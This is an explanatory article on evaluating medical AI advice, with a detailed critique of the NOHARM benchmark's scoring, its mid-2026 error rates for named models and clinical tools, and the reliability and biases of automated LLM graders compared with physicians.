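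An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe. If they disagree, it drops by one level. An action rated 9, 9 and 8 is therefore a moderate omission, even though two of the three physicians thought omitting it could cause severe harm. Wu and colleagues adopted this rule because judgements of severe harm are noisy and one or two unusually worried raters could otherwise inflate the results. As a result, the published rates of severe error exclude some errors that most of the raters considered severe.

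The panel agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options. Agreement means that the three ratings were within two points of each other, the usual definition for the RAND/UCLA method. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, even though one physician expected mild harm, another moderate harm and the third severe harm. The figure is good evidence that the physicians agreed on whether to take an action, but weaker evidence that they agreed on how much it mattered. They agreed on 84% of the options under a stricter definition, which requires two ratings to be identical and the third to be within one point of them.

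### From free text to a score

A model may write its management plan in any form, according to the code page of the ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, which hosts the benchmark. In the autograder, Gemini 3 Flash extracts the plan's actions and matches them to the options in the rubric, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reviews the matches. The autograder then marks each option as fully addressed, partly addressed or not addressed. In the team's own check, it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

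Two quantities summarise the verdicts. Recall is the share of the needed actions that the model recommended, so omissions lower it. Precision is the share of the model's recommendations that the physicians considered appropriate, so errors of commission lower it. Both count actions by weight, with 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. An action that the plan covers only in part, such as the right drug at a different dose, earns half credit, and uncertain actions get a one-third weighting. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

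F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall lies closer to the lower of the two, so a model cannot make up for poor recall by recommending very few actions, or for poor precision by recommending as many as possible.

In an invented case, an elderly woman has a new headache, a tender scalp and jaw pain when she chews. These symptoms suggest giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The rubric lists four needed actions with a total weight of 34: starting steroids the same day (24), arranging a biopsy of the artery (8), checking her blood sugar (1) and protecting her bones (1). A model recommends the steroids and the blood sugar check, which together weigh 25. It also suggests ibuprofen (weight 8), which can cause stomach bleeding in someone taking steroids.

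- recall = 25 ÷ 34 = 0.74
- precision = 25 ÷ (25 + 8) = 25 ÷ 33 = 0.76
- F1 = 0.75

If the same answer had left out the steroids, its recall would have been 1 ÷ 34, or 0.03. A model that left out the steroids but recommended the biopsy, the blood sugar check and the bone protection, and nothing harmful, would have had perfect precision but a recall of only 10 ÷ 34, or 0.29, and an F1 of 0.45. By a simple count, it would have scored higher than the first model, with three of the four needed actions instead of two.

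Wu and colleagues also report the share of cases with a potentially severe error, which is easier to interpret. In the invented case, the answer without steroids contains a severe error, but the first answer doesn't, despite the missing biopsy and the ibuprofen. This rate depends only on the physicians' ratings and the rule that severe ratings must be unanimous, not on the weights.

The team chose the weights by testing a grid of possible values, finding a region where small changes hardly affected the ranking of the models, and taking the lowest weights there that met its target for stability. This is a sensible way to keep the ranking from depending on an arbitrary choice. But the weights do not reflect a judgement by physicians or patients that one severe harm equals 24 mild ones, and a hospital with other priorities could reasonably weight the errors differently.

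A test that rewards completeness might also reward padding, as HealthBench did before OpenAI introduced its length correction. Wu and colleagues tested a penalty for answers longer than the longest expert reference, and the models' ranking barely changed. However, the prompt had already asked for answers of about 200 words, so there was probably little padding to penalise.

A less obvious gap is that precision counts only recommendations that match an option in the rubric. If a new model gives dangerous advice that none of the eight original models proposed, that advice has no rating and doesn't lower the score. The options come from models that were current in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may make different mistakes, so the list will need additions.

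### Results from mid-2026

The newest edition of the paper, from 13 July 2026, concentrates on 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. It dates the automated testing to May and June, although the team probably tested GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, somewhat later. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, list the rate for each system from a chart in the paper. A selection:

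| System | Type | Cases with a potentially severe error |
|---|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA | Clinical tool | 2.9% |
| Doximity Ask | Clinical tool | 4.8% |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical tool | 5.1% |
| Glass Health | Clinical tool | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Base model | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Base model | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Base model | 9.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Base model | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Base model | 13.6% |
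| MedGemma 27B | Medical model | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Base model | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Base model | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Base model | 19.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | Base model | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Base model | 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | Comparison | 37% |

The other nine models had error rates between 14.8% and 21.4%. The table predates GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Some later scores come from vendors. Medscape, a medical information company, announced on 29 November 2026 that its Clarus model had scored 88.6% on "NOHARM v2", against 86.2% for the best published competitor. Higher scores are better on that scale, so these figures are not comparable with the error rates above.

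Small differences in the table mean little. The 1,100 tasks are not independent, because each case appears in eleven versions and a model that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong too. Wu and colleagues put the correlation between results from the same case at 0.5 to 0.85. The standard formula for such clustered data divides the number of tasks by 1 + (11 − 1) × the correlation, which makes the 1,100 tasks equivalent to roughly 115 to 185 independent ones. A rate of 9% therefore has a margin of error of four or five percentage points in either direction. Comparisons between two systems are somewhat more precise because both answer the same cases, but the 0.1-point difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is still meaningless, and the order of the eleven models between 14% and 17% very probably is too.

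Surprisingly, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the older DeepSeek R1 had a lower rate than DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two older models are also the only ones in the main analysis that had helped generate the options, and a model may match the rubric more easily if the rubric includes its own suggestions. Two pairs are far too few to establish this, and chance or a change in style could also explain the results. A tester could check by adding options from newer models and having physicians rate them.

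### Compared with doing nothing

The last row of the table shows a hypothetical respondent who never recommends anything. This respondent can make only errors of omission, so the 37% in that row is also the share of cases with at least one action that all three physicians thought could cause severe harm if omitted. In the other 63%, a model can make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous.

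Llama 4 Maverick's rate of 24.6% is two thirds of the rate for doing nothing, which is a poor result for a system that writes a full plan every time. GPT-5.5's rate is about a quarter of the rate for doing nothing, and AMBOSS LiSA's is less than a tenth.

Every system in the study had a lower rate of potential harm than inaction. Wu and colleagues base a policy argument on this comparison. They say people who worry about harm from AI advice should also consider the harm from the alternative, because many patients wait a long time for a specialist and the delay can hurt them.

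The argument is reasonable but limited, because doing nothing is a very easy standard to beat. A primary care physician waiting for a specialist's reply usually starts with their own plan, and an AI tool helps only if it improves on that plan. The same paper reports a randomised trial with 101 physicians that makes this more demanding comparison.

### Why the clinical tools came out ahead

All four clinical tools had lower rates than all 20 language models, and the team found no statistically significant differences among the four. Medical training alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 20 included two models from MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, and these had rates of 14.4% and 21.4%.

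The clinical tools may have benefited from searching the medical literature, but also from the instructions that companies build into them. Wu and colleagues ran the test with no special prompt and with prompts that asked for a complete plan in 200 or 500 words. Asking for completeness improved the general models' results but worsened those of the clinical tools, probably because the tools already had carefully written instructions. A user could therefore close part of the gap between a base model and a tool by adding a sentence or two to the prompt, but not all of it, since the clinical tools as a group beat the four best general models under all three conditions.

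Another study had found the opposite a month earlier, as Palmer (2026) recounts in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* Researchers at NYU Langone Health gave general models and two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, 500 multiple-choice questions, 500 of OpenAI's health conversations and 100 questions that the hospital's own doctors had typed into a chatbot. The general models did better on all three sets. OpenEvidence objected that the general models could have seen the public questions in training, but that cannot explain the result on the 100 private questions. A third study then used more than 600 questions supplied by OpenEvidence, and physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of three general models.

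The type of question probably accounts for much of this. The NYU doctors tended to ask short questions, the OpenEvidence questions were far longer, and a NOHARM case requires a full plan for a complicated patient. The clinical tools' lead in NOHARM is good evidence about requests for such plans, but the ranking could be different for a doctor who wants a quick fact.

The four tools may also be better than clinical tools in general. Their makers had to give the researchers automated access, and according to Palmer, the team had already told companies how their products did when researchers typed in the 100 base cases by hand. A company with a bad result therefore had less reason to cooperate. UpToDate Expert AI does not appear in the paper.

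Every product tested both ways scored lower when the researchers typed the cases in by hand than when they used an automated connection. The manual tests took place first, in April and May, so the products may have improved before the automated ones. But doctors use the app rather than the automated connection, and nobody has yet shown that the two give equally safe answers.

The companies still advertised the results. Doximity boasted of outranking OpenEvidence, although their rates of severe errors differed by only 0.3 percentage points. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, complained to Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*, that the work had not been peer-reviewed and that a rigorous study would not let an AI system with a perfect memory ask for "re-tests". The paper reports one such request, made during the manual tests by a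 company that was in the middle of an update, and gives both results. Nadler's concern about memory is reasonable, since a product could retain questions it has already seen. To prevent this in the automated tests, the team requested connections without data storage. The team also found that systems scored about the same on published and unpublished cases.

### When is an action missing?

More than 80% of the severe errors in the July edition were omissions. Press reports that give 76.6% or 77% use the figure from the December 2025 edition. Recall was lower than precision for nearly every model, and omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models. The headline rates therefore depend heavily on how the grader decides that an action is missing.

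Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their autograder is very strict. It often records an omission when an answer implies an action without stating it. For example, if a plan replaces lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, with losartan because of a cough, any doctor would understand that the patient should stop taking lisinopril. The autograder may still record an omission because the plan doesn't explicitly say to stop it.

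Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, such as telling the patient which symptoms mean they should come back. Wu and colleagues think it plausible that neither language models nor generalist physicians treat all of this as part of answering a colleague's question. Some prompts explicitly asked for it, but the models and physicians still left some of it out.

The team replies that strict grading applies to every system alike, so the comparison between systems remains valid. They also found that the ranking changed little when they excluded whole categories of action, such as medication or counselling. Where an omission is only a matter of wording, they would blame a clinician who blindly treated the plan as complete more than they would blame the model.

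The first two replies support the ranking of the systems but not the rates themselves. If a third of the severe omissions were actions that the responses had implied, every rate in the table would be too high, even if the ranking were correct. The first reply is also weak because a strict grader applies the same rule to every system, but that rule penalizes terse systems most. Prompts that asked for completeness improved the general models, which suggests that some of their omissions came from brevity rather than a lack of knowledge.

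The third reply nearly redefines the measure. It treats GPT-5.5's 8.9% as the share of cases in which a doctor who did exactly and only what the answer recommended could severely harm the patient. How alarming that is depends on how doctors use the answers. Travis Zack, OpenEvidence's chief medical officer, told Palmer that doctors use the tool to find literature that informs but doesn't dictate their decisions. If so, many omissions are harmless because the doctor fills them in. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who co-chairs a physician review programme at Doximity, told Lazarus that errors of omission should be as close to zero as possible.

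Both men have ties to companies in the test, but Topol's position seems safer. A doctor who sees a wrong drug recommended can question it, but nothing alerts them to a missing step, and doctors usually consult a specialist tool about problems outside their own field. In the team's trial, physicians often failed to use good advice the AI gave them, so we can hardly assume they would reliably supply advice it left out.

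Physicians could measure the size of the problem by rereading a sample of the severe omissions and separating the actions that a competent reader would infer from those that are truly absent. The autograder's close agreement with physicians shows that it applies the rubric much as they do, but not that an implied action should count as missing.

### Academic raters and written cases

The specialists who rated the actions worked mainly at academic medical centres, and all the consultations came from one of them. These specialists may consider essential a test or referral that a community physician would leave until later, and the benchmark would then count omissions against a model that followed community practice. Wu and colleagues answer that the raters agreed closely and followed established methods. They also assigned reviewers from different institutions to limit the influence of local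 habits. But academic specialists could agree closely either because their shared view is correct or because it is customary among them. Having a panel of community physicians rate the same 4,249 options would be a better check. Meanwhile, the unanimity rule gives some protection, because omitting an action that only the more zealous specialists consider vital will not count as severe.

The case format is also a simplification. In a real electronic consultation, the specialist can look through the patient's record, whereas the model gets one block of text and one chance to answer. The team added clarifying details to compensate, and acknowledges that these may have improved the results of both models and physicians. NOHARM therefore cannot measure whether a model would notice that an important fact is missing and ask for it. Gathering information was the weak point of most models that *InclusionMed*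 examined on HealthBench Professional.

The cases also have no images, though ten of them are in dermatology, where doctors rely heavily on what they see. Wu and colleagues accept that this could underestimate systems that handle images well. They add that models have scored well on medical image tests even without the images, which suggests that the text contains most of what those tests measure. This is more a criticism of the image tests than a defence of leaving images out of the benchmark, since a doctor still needs to see a changing mole to assess it.

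### Why 8.9% is not a rate of injury

Klaus and MacCarthy, who write about technology policy, use the results to warn the general public that the best general model gives potentially severely harmful answers to healthcare questions almost one time in ten. They also describe the study as an examination of physicians' real interactions with language models, but the benchmark results come from software that sent the models rewritten versions of questions physicians had put to specialists. Those cases differ from that of a person who asks a chatbot about a sore throat.

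The error rate is unrepresentative of everyday questions because the cases were selected in two steps, both of which favour difficult cases in which good advice matters. Primary care physicians had already handled the problems they could and passed on the ones that puzzled them. The three physicians then searched the Stanford records for consultations of clinical significance. This selection is sensible in a safety test.

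An error would injure someone only if a doctor or patient also acted on the answer, nobody noticed the error in time, and the potential harm occurred. NOHARM does not estimate the probability of any of these steps. The results also don't carry over to hospital wards, because the consultations came from outpatients whose problems were puzzling but mostly not urgent. A missed action can harm an acutely ill patient much faster, so the rate of severe error on wards could be higher than in the table, even for a model with the same medical knowledge.

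## How far automated graders agree with physicians

A language model decides which actions a plan has left out in NOHARM, and which criteria a reply has met in HealthBench. If physicians would have decided differently, the published scores are wrong, however good the cases and rubrics are. Researchers can check this by having physicians grade a sample of the same answers. Some have found that the grader agrees with physicians as closely as physicians agree with one another, while others have found very little agreement. The difference depends largely on what the grader has to decide.

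### The grader's instructions

A grading prompt usually contains the question, the model's answer, something to compare the answer with, and the format for the verdict. Warner and colleagues published the prompt they wrote for CareQA, a set of open-ended medical exam questions. Their prompt includes a reference answer and asks for four true-or-false verdicts: whether the model's answer makes the same main claim, whether it includes the details the question depends on, whether it adds claims that could change the mark, and whether it contains a critical error such as unsafe advice. The grader writes a short comparison, then puts each verdict between fixed tags so that a program can extract it.

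Under the CareQA prompt, missing information alone does not count as a critical error. That makes sense for an exam question, but in NOHARM the same rule would have excluded most of the severe errors.

In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) gave their graders no reference answer or case-specific rubric. Five open models of modest size scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven types of harm, one type at a time, with a definition and three example questions as guidance. Software took the median of the five scores for each type and labelled an answer "Critical" if any median reached 0.4. But the prompt had defined scores from 0.2 to 0.5 as minor concerns. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge that some answers may therefore have been labelled "Critical" because of minor concerns.

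Most automated medical graders are general-purpose models given a prompt but no extra training. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, 132 of which relied on prompt design. Only 18 combined several graders' verdicts, and 10 gave the grader extra training. The most common grader was GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers validate an automated grader by having physicians grade stored answers without seeing its verdicts, then comparing the physicians' grades with the grader's. At least two physicians should grade the same answers, because their agreement with each other shows how much agreement a grader could reasonably reach.

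The percentage of matching verdicts is easy to understand but flatters a grader when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed share of verdicts that match, and pₑ is the share expected to match if each rater gave verdicts at random but kept their own overall proportions of yes and no.

Suppose a physician and a grader each answer a yes-or-no question 100 times and disagree ten times, with the disagreements split evenly:

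| Question | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | Matching | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the needed action present? | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Is the answer harmful? | 2 | 88 | 10 | 90% | 87% | 0.23 |

In the first row, each rater says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. In the second row, each rater says yes 7% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87, and kappa is 0.03 ÷ 0.13 = 0.23. The raters agree on 90% of the answers in the second row, but they agree that an answer is harmful in only two cases.

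In practice, raters can agree on most items and still have a much lower kappa. Li, Li and colleagues cite a grader that matched experts on 80% of items but had a kappa of only 0.59. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed with one another on 80% to 89% of answers, depending on which model wrote them, but their mean kappa was 0.61. The gap between percent agreement and kappa was widest for answers from two small models that were rarely right.

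Kappa, by contrast, can understate agreement. When nearly every verdict is "safe", a few disagreements can make it very low even though the raters almost always match. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside kappa. Full counts of each type of agreement and disagreement are even more useful, because they show whether the grader missed harm or flagged harm where there was none.

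### Single actions and criteria

Wu and colleagues checked NOHARM's grader against 1,410 labels from three physicians, each for a single action. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes confusing "partly addressed" with "fully addressed" less than confusing "not addressed" with "fully addressed". The mean kappa was 0.804 between the grader and the physicians, and 0.784 among the physicians themselves. Replacing the model that reviews the matches hardly changed the grader's kappa, which was 0.816 using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.801 using Gemini 3.1 Pro.

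This is good evidence that the grader can stand in for a physician at this task. The difference of 0.02 is probably noise, so it doesn't show that the grader is better than a physician. The sample is also small. At about 42 options per case, 1,410 labels amount to about 33 complete answers, whereas the main analysis covered 26,400. The kappa combines actions of every severity, so the grader's accuracy on the few severe ones could be higher or lower.

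On HealthBench, the automated grader also agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but this is weaker evidence of its accuracy because physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, quote the HealthBench results as macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to criteria met and unmet. Agreement between the grader and physicians ranged from 0.572 to 0.706, and agreement between physicians from 0.569 to 0.730. Random guessing would score about 0.5 or less, so a grader that matches physicians on HealthBench can still often be wrong.

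*ClinConsensus* compared three graders with two groups of physicians on 82,500 rubric decisions per group. GPT-5.1 with strict instructions averaged 0.759 on the same measure. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, scored 0.777, and a grader trained for the benchmark reached 0.826. Greater general ability evidently did not help much. The hard decisions often concerned broadly sensible replies that only implied a follow-up plan or the threshold for seeking emergency care, so a grader mainly had to learn how literally physicians read a rubric.

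Automated graders seem to apply rubrics more literally than physicians do. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, GPT-5 agreed with physicians more closely on criteria for undesirable content (0.920 on a statistic similar to kappa) than on those for required content (0.768). Two other graders showed the same pattern. The physicians were probably more willing than the graders to give credit for required content. This supports the suspicion that some of the omissions counted in NOHARM are actions a doctor would consider implied, though the evidence comes from a different test.

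### Overall marks

Shen, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Oral Health Consultations*, got much worse results. They asked six chatbots nine questions from the World Dental Federation's website, once on each of two dates, which produced 108 answers. Two dental clinicians and three Chinese language models then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness.

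The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. It was 0.860 for the two clinicians' average score, 0.538 for the three automated graders' average, and 0.215 between clinicians and graders. The automated scores were 0.39 points lower than the clinicians' on average. For individual answers, the expected difference ranged from 1.69 points below the clinicians' score to 0.91 above it, so adding a constant to the automated scores would not have corrected the disagreement.

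The comparison somewhat favoured the clinicians, two of the study's authors, who had practised together on sample answers and had a third expert settle their larger disagreements. The automated graders got the criteria but no practice. Nine questions are also too few to judge automated grading in general. Still, the graders and clinicians disagreed most on preventive care and safety advice for special groups of patients, where overlooking an omission could do harm.

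Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa justify using a jury of five models by citing an even lower figure, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.042 between language models acting as judges. Krippendorff's alpha resembles kappa but allows any number of raters, and a value of 0.042 is close to chance. By convention, values above 0.67 are acceptable and values above 0.80 are good, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services.

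*Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026) tested nine models as graders, though not on medical answers. Each model scored 120 "video x pack" items three times. Each was consistent with itself, and a program correctly identified which model had produced a set of rubric scores in 77% of cases. So the models applied stable but different standards. This is a reason to distrust overall scores from a single grader, but the study did not measure how far graders disagree about medical harm.

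No-Harm-Jury's own data, from 2,849 answers to medical questions, show a milder disagreement. Correlations between pairs of graders' scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. Gemma 3 27B was the strictest grader, with an average harm score of 0.158, more than twice Ministral 14B's 0.072. Yet these two had the highest correlation of any pair, so they tended to agree on which answers were worse but not on how bad they were. One grader used 28 different values on the 0-to-1 scale, while another used just three values for nearly all its scores.

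Taking the median limits the influence of one outlying grader, but it doesn't help when most of the graders make the same mistake. No physician checked the verdicts, so the share of answers to MedQA questions that physicians would consider unsafe could be very different from the 13.4% that the jury labelled critical.

### Why checklists produce more agreement

To give an overall mark, a grader has to notice what is wrong with an answer, decide how much each fault matters and turn that into a number. If two physicians notice the same missing warning, one might deduct one point and the other three. The people who write a rubric make most of these decisions beforehand. The grader then only has to check, for example, whether the plan for a woman with suspected giant cell arteritis includes steroids the same day. That check doesn't require knowing that she could lose her sight without them.

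In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specifications, agreement beyond chance was 0.836 across nine automated gradings of nearly 40,000 yes-or-no items. A single automated grading agreed with a human reviewer about as well as two human reviewers agreed with each other (kappa 0.74 and 0.75). In medicine, Li, Akhtar and colleagues found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for partly structured tasks and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning, although the studies used different measures.

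Agreement between automated graders and human raters can vary widely by criterion, even when the questions are yes-or-no. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three graders with a human consensus on replies to people showing signs of psychosis. The seven criteria included whether the reply validated a delusion and whether it failed to refer the person for help. Overall kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, but the values for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another comparison, in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and argues that researchers should validate each criterion separately. This is sound advice because a grader with a good average could still regularly misjudge the one criterion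 about emergencies.

With rubrics, some of the disagreement also arises earlier, when physicians decide what to include. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) ranked the same AI-written clinical notes using different clinicians' rubrics. The rankings correlated at only about 0.4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A grader that applied every rubric perfectly could therefore still rank the notes differently depending on whose rubric it used. NOHARM reduces this problem by having three physicians rate every action independently.

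### Biases and their checks

Few medical studies report testing their graders for bias. Of the 49 that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 36 reported no such test and 13 involved no human evaluators. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 studies of language-model systems for health that search documents before answering, in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. Language models graded the answers in 41 of those studies, and only 15 of the 41 described any control for bias. Some teams may have run checks that they didn't report.

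A grader may favour answers from its own model or its developer's other models, a bias called self-preference. Wu and colleagues tested for this by having graders from several developers mark the same answers, and OpenAI's models still scored highest under graders from Anthropic and Google. In No-Harm-Jury, Ministral 14B wrote every answer and was also the most lenient grader. It never graded another model's work, so the data cannot show whether it favoured itself or was lenient in general.

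Graders can also be biased against their own answers. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of the risk posed by merchants, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave themselves lower scores. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by deducting a standard amount from the scores models give themselves. They can instead hide the name of the model that wrote the answer, choose a grader from a different developer, or publish the ranking from each of several graders.

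Li, Akhtar and colleagues raise the related concern that a GPT grader may miss errors that GPT models commonly make, because models from one family have probably learned from similar text. Adding a second GPT grader would not reveal these errors. GPT models were the only graders in 27 of the 49 studies. A physician-written rubric reduces the risk, because the grader has to check whether an action appears in the text, not whether it is correct.

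**Length bias.** A grader may score a longer answer higher even when the extra text earns no points. Testers can check for this by adding sentences without medical content to stored answers and grading them again, so that any rise in the score is due to length alone. Only one of the 49 studies tested for length bias. OpenAI's length correction and the penalty that Wu and colleagues tried both adjust the score after grading, so neither shows whether padding changes the grader's verdicts. Setting a word limit in the prompt reduces the problem before grading.

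**Severity miscalibration** occurs when a grader recognises an error but rates it as more or less dangerous than it is. None of the 49 studies tested for this. Researchers could test for it by giving the grader errors that physicians have already rated and counting how often it rates them too high or too low. NOHARM largely avoids the problem because physicians set the severity in advance. In No-Harm-Jury the graders set it themselves, so physicians would have to rate a sample of the answers before anyone could choose a sensible threshold for "Critical".

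Automated graders can mark a correct answer wrong when they apply an outdated guideline. If a new guideline shortens a course of antibiotics from seven days to five, a new model that recommends five days will score lower under last year's rubric than an older model that recommends seven, even though the new model's answer is now the correct one. A grader that relies on medical knowledge from its training can make the same mistake. Physicians can test for this by giving the grader pairs of answers, one based on the old guideline and one on the new. Evaluators can address it by dating each rubric item, reviewing the affected items when a guideline changes, and giving the grader the current text. Only 6 of the 134 studies in Li, Li and colleagues' review supplied the grader with retrieved documents.

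### When severe errors are rare

Even a good grader can greatly distort a low error rate. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 30 (3%) contain a severe error. The grader catches 90% of the severe errors and wrongly flags 2% of the safe answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe error | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Safe | 19.4 | 950.6 | 970 |
| Total | 46.4 | 953.6 | 1,000 |

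The grader flags 4.6% of the answers as harmful, about one and a half times the true rate. Of its 46 flags, 19 (41%) are false. Yet its labels are correct for 97.8% of the answers, and its kappa is 0.70, which many researchers would present as good. There are 32 safe answers for every harmful one, so even a small error rate among the safe answers produces many false flags.

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with imperfect medical tests. The usual correction, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, also works for automated graders, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. In the notation of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), it is

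θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where θ is the true rate, p is the rate the grader reports, q₁ is the share of harmful answers it flags (its sensitivity) and q₀ is the share of safe answers it passes (its specificity). In the example,

θ = (0.0464 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0264 ÷ 0.88 = 0.03

The correction recovers the true 3%, but it doesn't identify which flags are false. It also requires accurate values for q₀ and q₁, which researchers must estimate from physician-graded answers. If the grader really flags 3% of safe answers instead of 2%, the same reported rate of 4.6% implies a true rate of 1.9%. If it flags 1%, the true rate is 4.1%. Measuring a false-flag rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 answers that physicians have labeled safe, far more than most validation studies have.

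A published rate should therefore have a margin of error that includes uncertainty about the grader. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, calculated one by repeatedly resampling both the graded material and the grader's estimated error rates. When the reported rate is below the false-flag rate, the formula gives a negative number, which the study replaces with zero. That zero isn't evidence of safety, and no formula can recover errors from a grader that reports none. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), for example, a grader of automated transaction agents flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

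Comparisons between models can also go wrong if researchers estimate the grader's error rates once and use them for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a terser model also has a true rate of 3%, but the grader wrongly flags 4% of its safe answers because they leave more unsaid. The measured rate is then 6.6%, and correcting it with the first model's false-alarm rate of 2% lowers it only to 5.2%, so the terser model looks much more dangerous although the two are equally safe.

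When a grader checks actions one at a time, its mistakes accumulate over a case. If omitting any one of three actions in a case would be a severe error, and the grader wrongly marks each as missing 2% of the time, it will find a severe error in nearly 6% of perfect answers.

### Choosing and changing the grader

Warner and colleagues chose the graders for *Medmarks* by comparing ten small and medium-sized models from four developers. They stored one model's answers to a sample of questions and had every candidate grade them. On the questions where the graders disagreed most, people compared the verdicts without knowing which grader had produced them. If two candidates did about equally well, the team chose the cheaper one.

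GPT-5 mini became the main grader for nearly all the open-ended tests, usually paired with a second model. The second model was Gemini 3 Flash for most verdicts, but Grok 4.1 Fast for numerical ratings because Gemini's were far too generous. GPT-5 mini is the only grader on HealthBench, where it replaced GPT-4.1. The selection procedure shows which candidate grader people preferred on difficult items, but measuring how often the chosen grader agrees with physicians would require a separate validation.

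A long-running test will eventually need a new grader, because developers withdraw old models and release better ones. Changing the grader can look like a change in safety. The grader in the example above reported 4.6% for a model with a true rate of 3%. If its replacement wrongly flags only 1% of safe answers, it will report 3.7% for a later release with the same true rate, and the fall of a fifth will be due entirely to the new grader.

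Testers can avoid this by keeping every model's original answers and rescoring them all with the new grader. The earlier model's rate then also becomes 3.7%, and the apparent improvement disappears. If nobody stored the answers, the old and new scores belong in separate series. Rescoring is necessary even when the two graders have similar kappas, because one may miss more errors and the other may raise more false flags, so that they agree equally well with physicians but report different rates. Testers also need to log the grader's exact version, not just an alias.

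### When clinicians need to review answers

Physicians should grade a sample before a grader is first used, and again whenever the grader, its prompt or the rubric changes, a tested model writes in a noticeably different style, or a new type of case is introduced. Li, Li and colleagues describe a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its kappa with human raters was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones, so agreement on the original concepts would have been a poor predictor of agreement on the altered ones.

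Between these occasions, clinicians can concentrate on the flagged answers. In the example with 1,000 answers, a physician who spent five minutes on each of the 46 flagged answers would finish in about four hours and could remove the 19 false flags. The three missed errors are much harder to find, because they are among the 954 unflagged answers and a random sample of 100 would probably contain none of them.

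Planting errors takes less work than other ways of estimating how much a grader misses. A physician takes sound answers, deletes an essential action or inserts a dangerous one, and checks whether the grader detects the change. Planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones, so the grader's sensitivity to natural errors is probably no higher than this test suggests. It is also useful for a physician to review answers on which two graders disagree, although two graders can agree and both be wrong.

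The team has to decide in advance whose verdict counts when physicians disagree. In one study that Li, Li and colleagues cite, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Reporting only the higher figure would have made the grader look far more reliable.

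## Tests that change the case or put pressure on the model

Researchers change a written case to test whether a model would give the same advice if the patient told the story differently, and whether the model used the facts that made its advice right. A grader that agrees with physicians can show only that the model answered the original case correctly.

### Changes that should and should not matter

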